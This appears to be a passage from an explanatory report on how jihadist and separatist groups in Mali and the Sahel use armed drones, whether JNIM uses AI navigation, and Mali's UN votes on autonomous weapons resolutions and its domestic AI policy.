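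JNIM's entries on the list for the rest of 2024 are for surveillance. Drone attacks became frequent in early 2025 and spread across borders. In February JNIM dropped explosives on army positions at Djibo in Burkina Faso, and in April it probably carried out a one-way drone attack in Togo that killed five soldiers. On 23 May it used three one-way attack drones in an assault on the Dioura base in central Mali and briefly held the town. On 12 June a strike on a training centre at Tiby injured about 30 recruits. Milnes and Lyammouri count over a dozen coordinated operations by then.

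Later counts are higher. In October 2025 Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, reported at least 17 armed drone attacks by JNIM. By February 2026 ACLED had recorded 69 JNIM drone strikes in Mali and Burkina Faso since 2023, and one more in Togo, according to a BBC report reprinted in Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*. Four months of new attacks are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Lawfare's figure is a minimum, and ACLED's local reports probably included many small strikes that others missed.

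Most of these strikes hit soldiers and allied militias, but ACLED's Héni Nsaibia told the BBC that some had hit civilians, including at markets in communities that JNIM saw as siding with the government. The army's drones have also struck markets.

The separatists had reason to want drones after the army and Wagner captured Kidal, their stronghold, in November 2023. Laessing says that Turkish drones gave the attackers their advantage. Ramadane said after Tinzaouaten that his movement had spent ten months acquiring drones and training a team to fly them, which means the work began in the autumn of 2023, around the time Kidal fell.

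Their first strikes after the battle did little damage. In September 2024, a CSP drone hit an army camp at Goundam and damaged a wall. Eleven days later, drones that probably belonged to the CSP bombed a camp in Timbuktu, damaging vehicles and breaking up a celebration. Milnes and Lyammouri's list has 13 entries for the CSP and FLA between the battle and late June 2025. The last is an attack on a convoy between Niafunké and Léré.

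The FLA then improved faster than JNIM. In February 2025 it attacked Tessalit airport with a larger surveillance aircraft that it had converted to carry weapons. It said it had brought down a helicopter, which the army denied. In June it hit an Africa Corps convoy with an FPV drone able to damage armoured vehicles. It then struck the posts from which crews flew the army's TB2s, at Tessalit in September and at Kidal in October. It is the only armed group in the Sahel to have publicly announced a dedicated drone unit.

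By July 2026 Lyammouri and Milnes had recorded 245 drone incidents by four armed groups in seven countries. They found that JNIM still attacked most often but had shown no new capability for over a year. It mainly drops explosives from reusable drones. The FLA attacks less often but more precisely. Footage from both groups often shows a second strike on people trying to reach cover after the first, many of them already wounded. The laws of war forbid attacks on soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight, so some of these strikes may be war crimes.

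Nasr says that in February 2026 one of the FLA's own explosive FPV drones killed the son of Al-Ghabass Ag Intalla, an FLA leader, while the son was handling it during an attack on a Russian convoy.

### Did the groups teach each other?

The best-known link between the two groups is Colonel Hussein Ghulam, who left the separatists for JNIM in mid-2024. Reports have since connected him with JNIM's drone operations, including those at Dioura and Tiby. Milnes and Lyammouri say his current role is unverified, although they list him as the leader of both attacks.

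Nasr reported in March 2025 that the FLA and JNIM had since made a formal agreement. Under it, the FLA accepted a form of Islamic law, and the two groups would share the running of towns and have an exchange of "assets and of capabilities". Nasr gives the example of roadside bombs, which the FLA cannot make and got from JNIM. He doesn't say that drones or pilots moved between the groups.

JNIM armed a drone first, the FLA later flew the more advanced types, and both used FPV drones in attacks in February 2025, so the dates don't suggest that one group simply taught the other. Ghulam may have brought knowledge to JNIM, but the groups could also have watched each other or learnt from films of the war in Ukraine. Malik Samuel, a researcher in Nigeria, told the BBC that foreign fighters had influenced and trained the region's jihadists. Commercial drones are easy to buy, so the groups did not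 have to rely on one teacher.

### The offensive of April 2026

On 25 April 2026 the FLA and JNIM attacked Bamako, the nearby garrison town of Kati, Gao, Sévaré, Mopti and Kidal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s mercenaries left Malian city under escort by rebels*. In Kati a suicide bomber in a vehicle killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, whom Nasr calls the Russians' "main man" in the government. On 28 April JNIM announced a siege of the capital.

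Africa Corps fought for two days at Kidal and then left under rebel escort. Before it left, it and the Malian troops set fire to the runway and buildings of the former UN camp. ACLED's *Héni Nsaibia on fall of Kidal as a turning point* (2026) called the loss a "major strategic setback" and noted other withdrawals, from Ber and Tessit. According to Janes, Africa Corps put the attackers at 10,000 to 12,000 and said they had failed to achieve their objectives. The government did survive, and it kept control of Bamako's airport.

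Nasr explains the retreat by saying that the Russians did not have enough helicopters, drones and men to defend every base at once, so they concentrated on Bamako and Kati. The garrison at Kidal knew it was too far away for help to arrive in time to prevent another Tinzaouaten, so it accepted a deal.

### How much did the drones decide?

Denton, reporting on the fall of Kidal, stresses the FLA's "sophisticated use of drones" and points to a video of a drone assault on a Russian camp there. Lyammouri and Milnes rank the FLA among the world's most advanced armed groups in drone use. When asked about the weapons used in the offensive, Nasr answered "Nothing groundbreaking" and listed rifles, rocket launchers, pickups, motorcycles with machine guns, and drones for watching the battlefield. He credits better command, especially at Kati, where the attackers had studied the ground, learnt from earlier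 failures and kept the soldiers busy while the bomber got through.

The evidence from Kidal favours Nasr. Lyammouri and Milnes found only four drone strike runs in the footage the FLA released from the operation, which they call restrained for an offensive of this size. They conclude that the group lacked aircraft and pilots rather than skill. The FLA may have held back some footage, but it had good reason to show its successes. Four strikes, or even several times as many, would not by themselves drive out a garrison, and a car bomb caused the most important death of the offensive.

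But drones also contribute to the command that Nasr admires. He says the groups monitor their battles "in a skillful way", and they do this partly with drones. In June 2025 JNIM used a drone to watch its attack on the army base at Boulkessi, which killed more than 100 soldiers. Milnes and Lyammouri's list doesn't attribute any of those deaths to the drone, but commanders have a large advantage when they can see where the defenders are. By comparison, the FLA killed two soldiers and wounded 13 when it attacked a camp at Soumpi with three FPV drones a week earlier.

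Armed drones have probably mattered more between the big battles than during them. Lyammouri told AFP that FPV drones let the FLA avoid directly confronting a better-equipped enemy. The strikes on TB2 control posts may also have weakened the army's air cover in the north before April, although pro-government sources dispute the damage at Tessalit. Laessing considers the groups' drones inferior to the army's Turkish ones. Drones have narrowed the army's advantage in the air, but the FLA and JNIM took Kidal mainly because they attacked in many places at once and the Russians could not defend them all.

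### Does JNIM use AI to navigate?

WAVN's *JNIM’s Use of Armed Drones Escalates in Sahel, Undermining Regional Security*, a short news item on Milnes and Lyammouri's 2025 paper, states that JNIM "reportedly" uses drones with "AI-based navigation to evade detection". It names no place or attack where this happened.

The paper doesn't report that. Milnes and Lyammouri suggest that JNIM may be using AI models that run without an internet connection to help its members modify drones and plan flights. They point to uses in other conflicts, but offer no captured computer, witness or wreckage as evidence. They say greater autonomy on board the drone "could emerge over time". Their wording becomes more certain during the paper, from tools that "may be supporting" the group to "the use of offline AI tools" in the conclusion, which may be why the news item overstated their claim.

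The two claims are very different. Someone who asks a chatbot how to repair or program a drone still has to fly it or set its route, whereas with AI navigation, software on the aircraft would find the way. A drone with AI navigation would be an autonomous weapon only if it also selected and attacked the target.

Goxho mentions a similar claim from a February 2026 UN report, that offline AI tools help drones avoid detection and jamming. That passage is about Islamic State's West Africa Province, which fights mainly in Nigeria, rather than JNIM. Lyammouri and Milnes' 2026 paper does not attribute AI navigation to JNIM either. The AI in its title refers to their own computer simulation of attacks and defences.

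### The "swarm" at Gao

On 11 March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against Camp Firhoun, the military base at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes call it the first claimed drone swarm by an armed group in the region. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 drones, most of the first wave, but failed against the second. Satellite images from the next day show no major damage, and the army said the same.

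Human pilots flew these drones. Lyammouri and Milnes, citing a post by Nasr on the social network X, put the number of pilots at 18. If the two waves were of similar size, about a dozen drones were in the air at a time, few enough for each to have its own pilot. The attack needed good timing and a lot of practice, but no software to coordinate the aircraft.

Whether the attack was a swarm depends on the definition. Lyammouri and Milnes use the word for any large coordinated launch, as most reports did. They note that this fits the lowest category of the US Government Accountability Office, which allows control from the ground. It doesn't meet the definitions of NATO or the US Department of Homeland Security, which require drones to be autonomous and communicate with each other in flight.

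The FLA's other known attacks also point to human control. Pilots steer its FPV drones in real time, and a cable connects a fibre-optic drone to its pilot. No published evidence shows that either group has used a drone that chose its own target.

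## What has Mali's government done about AI, at the United Nations and at home?

Mali voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and for the second in 2024. Published lists show that it voted for the third in 2025. Mali did not explain its opposition to the first resolution when the Assembly's disarmament committee considered the text, but it was probably following Russia. At home, Mali has a data protection law and a public centre for AI and robotics.

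### What resolution 78/241 did

By 2023, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for almost a decade. They met as a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The group works by consensus, so a single state can stop a proposal. Human Rights Watch (2024) wrote that a handful of major military powers had repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate a binding treaty there.

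The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and all UN members can vote, including states outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In early October 2023, the UN Secretary-General urged states to conclude a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. Austria submitted a draft resolution on these weapons to the Assembly on 11 October. It became resolution 78/241, which Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, called the first UN resolution on the subject.

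In the resolution, the General Assembly voiced concern about the effect of autonomous weapons on international security, affirmed that international law applies to them and asked the Secretary-General for a report on states' views. It also asked him to invite comments from organizations outside government, including the Red Cross and industry, and put the subject on its agenda for the following year. The resolution did not ban the weapons or open treaty negotiations. But the report and the agenda item gave the Assembly in New York a continuing role in a debate that Russia wanted to keep in Geneva.

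### How Mali voted

A disarmament draft goes first to the First Committee, where all UN members can vote, and then to the full Assembly.

| Date | Vote | For–against–abstaining | Mali |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | First Committee, draft of resolution 78/241 | 164–5–8 | Against |
| 22 December 2023 | General Assembly, resolution 78/241 | 152–4–11 | Against |
| 2 December 2024 | General Assembly, resolution 79/62 | 166–3–15 | In favour |
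| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly, resolution 80/57 | 164–6–7 | Listed in favour |

Belarus, India, Niger and Russia also voted against the draft in committee. Every other African state that voted was in favour, including Burkina Faso, the third member of the Alliance of Sahel States. In the December vote Niger abstained, leaving Mali, Belarus, India and Russia opposed. The two votes were seven weeks apart because the Assembly had postponed the text so that its budget committee could examine the cost.

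The UN library's entry for the first resolution, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), confirms the December total. The 2024 entry, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), lists each state's vote, including Mali's yes. The 2025 entry, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), gives only the totals, so Mali's yes vote that year is a little less certain.

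The UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons again in autumn 2026. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states voted in favour, but we don't know whether Mali was one of them.

### The votes on single paragraphs

In 2023, the First Committee voted separately on 11 paragraphs of the draft before voting on the whole text. Mali abstained on seven and opposed four, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023).

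| Subject of the paragraph | For–against–abstaining | Against, besides Mali |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights (preamble) | 148–5–8 | Belarus, India, North Korea, Russia |
| Conferences on the subject held elsewhere (preamble) | 147–4–11 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Inviting views from outside governments | 152–3–9 | Belarus, Russia |
| Returning to the subject the next year | 154–3–9 | Belarus, Russia |

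Mali, Belarus and Russia voted identically on all 11 paragraphs and on the draft as a whole. No other state voted the same way. India opposed three paragraphs, including two on which Mali abstained. Niger abstained on every paragraph and voted against the draft as a whole.

Mali abstained on the request for a report, the most important part of the draft, but then voted against letting the Red Cross and others contribute to that report. This is a strange combination for a government to reach independently. Russia had announced the same combination at the start of the meeting, so any delegation in the room could have copied it.

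### Russia's reasons

Russia's delegate, Mr Belousov, argued that the draft would undermine the expert group in Geneva, which he called "the only and best forum" for the subject. He said the group included all the states doing serious work on these weapons and balanced humanitarian concerns against the needs of defence. He also said that moving the debate elsewhere would divide it.

He also objected that the draft dwelt on the dangers of autonomous weapons and ignored their benefits. Russia thought such weapons could make fewer mistakes than human operators and could help against terrorists and mines. It considered existing international law sufficient and opposed both a new treaty and a moratorium.

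Many states that voted for the draft, including the United States, Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea, agreed with Russia that the CCW was the right place for these talks. The American delegate rejected any parallel process but said that the Secretary-General's report could contribute to the work in Geneva. A state that only wanted to protect the Geneva talks could therefore have voted for the draft or abstained, as China and Turkey did.

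Egypt disagreed with Russia more fundamentally. Its delegate said an algorithm could never determine what was ethical, even if it could work out what was legal. He blamed the slow progress in Geneva on states that believed they could stay dominant in the technology, and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

### Why did Mali vote no?

Mali did not explain its vote in the committee. Neither did Belarus or Niger, so Russia and India were the only opponents to give reasons. The main evidence for why Mali voted no is therefore its other votes and its circumstances at the time.

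#### Following Russia

The 12 matching votes are strong evidence that Mali followed Russia on this draft. Mali also had good reason to please Russia, because Wagner fighters helped the Malian army capture Kidal that month.

Mali did not always vote with Russia in the same session. On the morning of the committee vote, Russia alone opposed resolutions supporting the treaties against cluster munitions and landmines. Mali, which belongs to both treaties, voted for the resolutions. It also supported texts on the arms trade and ammunition management, on which Russia abstained. France and Germany had drafted the ammunition text, so hostility to France does not explain Mali's votes either.

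The United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts 56 First Committee Texts* gives more examples from the Assembly's votes that December. Mali and Russia were among nine states that voted against a resolution on threats in space, and Mali opposed all 11 paragraphs that went to a separate vote. The two were also among nine states that voted against a programme on state behaviour in cyberspace. But Mali did not join Russia in voting against a ban on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, or against a roadmap towards nuclear disarmament.

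| Subject, 2023 session | Russia | Mali |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Against | Against |
| Threats in space | Against | Against |
| State behaviour in cyberspace | Against | Against |
| Cluster munitions | Against | In favour |
| Landmines | Against | In favour |
| Radiological weapons | Against | Not against |
| Nuclear disarmament roadmap | Against | Not against |

The three texts on which Mali joined Russia each started or extended a UN process that Russia did not want: a report and an agenda item on autonomous weapons, a new working group on space, and a permanent body on cyberspace. The cyberspace text also competed with a Russian draft. Russia may have asked friendly governments for help on these texts in particular, though there is no public evidence that it did. Mali already had its own commitments on landmines and cluster munitions.

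#### Protecting its drones

Mali had been flying armed Turkish drones for about a year, but it seems to have had little reason to fear that the resolution would restrict them. The resolution imposed no restrictions, and human crews choose the drones' targets. Turkey itself abstained rather than voting against the resolution.

Mali's later votes also count against this explanation. It voted for the second resolution within days of displaying its first Akincis, its largest drones. If worry about its drones had led Mali to vote no in 2023, it should have been more worried by then.

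Mali could have had a narrower fear, that a debate without an agreed definition of autonomous weapons would spread to drones in general. Turkey's delegate complained that states still had no definition after years of talks, and worried about the effect on civilian technology. But he was explaining an abstention, and Mali's change of vote a year later is also hard to reconcile with this fear.

Mali's government is at war with JNIM, so Russia's claim that autonomous weapons are useful against terrorists might also have appealed to it, though nothing Mali said in the committee suggests that it did.

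#### Agreeing about the forum

India voted no because it thought a second process would duplicate the work in Geneva. It also objected to the draft's references to ideas that states had not agreed on, such as regional stability. Mali could have shared these objections, but in the votes on individual paragraphs it sided with Russia rather than India. In 2024, Mali supported a resolution that moved more of the debate to New York than the first one had.

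#### Instructions or error

Mali's no vote was probably not a mistake. Pressing the wrong button once would not produce 12 votes identical to Russia's, and Mali voted no again seven weeks later. Nor did Mali ask for a correction, as Jamaica and Niger did over another text that morning, when each told the UN that it had meant to abstain but was recorded as voting in favour. An error is more plausible for Niger, which abstained 11 times, voted no once and then abstained again in December.

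It is quite possible, though, that nobody senior in Bamako thought about autonomous weapons at all. A small delegation has to vote on dozens of disarmament texts in a few days. Mali's delegation may have had a general instruction to support Russia on certain contested texts, or may have followed Russia when it had no instruction. In either case, its vote would be very weak evidence of what the government thinks of these weapons.

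### The change of vote in 2024

Resolution 79/62 went further than the first resolution. Human Rights Watch (2024) described it as creating a new forum under UN auspices, and Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reported that it provided for informal talks in New York in 2025. Russia had warned against this kind of move away from Geneva.

Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso voted yes. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted no, and India and Turkey abstained. Wagner was still fighting beside Mali's army, so the alliance with Russia had not ended. Mali may have voted differently from Russia because Russia put less pressure on its allies this time, because Mali disliked being so isolated in Africa, or because a different official handled the issue. No public evidence favours one of these explanations over the others.

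The three Sahel allies split in the 2023 committee vote but agreed in 2024. Their agreement is weak evidence of coordination, because 166 states voted yes in 2024 and three allies would often agree by chance in a majority that large.

### What Mali's yes votes commit it to

Voting yes on the 2025 resolution committed Mali to very little, because a state could support it and still oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), which covers the committee stage, the resolution called on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) talks in Geneva to complete the elements of an international agreement, with a view to future negotiations.

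The talks in Geneva have since progressed slowly. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

A CCW conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that this fell well short of the binding ban many states wanted. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an AP story, described it as more talks without a firm commitment. Mali's votes in New York do not show whether it wants the new instrument to be binding or which weapons it wants covered.

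### AI policy at home

Mali's main law on personal data dates from May 2013, seven years before the first of the two coups. It sets rules for collecting and using personal information and provides for a supervisory authority, known by its French initials, APDP. The law was not a response to AI, but it is relevant because many AI systems process personal data.

The state also has a centre for AI and robotics. Some of the country's best-known AI work comes from RobotsMali, an organisation in Bamako that develops tools for Bambara, Mali's most widely spoken language. It has used AI to help produce children's books and has worked on speech recognition software in the language. The work fits the language policy of the military government, whose 2023 constitution made Mali's national languages official and reduced French to a working language.

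The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. It encourages governments to write their own strategies but does not bind them. Mali, still suspended from the Union, had no part in the decision.

A data protection law can limit how an office stores fingerprints but is not designed to govern how a drone crew chooses targets. We don't know whether Mali has adopted a national AI strategy, how much it spends on its AI centre, or whether its army has any rules on military AI.
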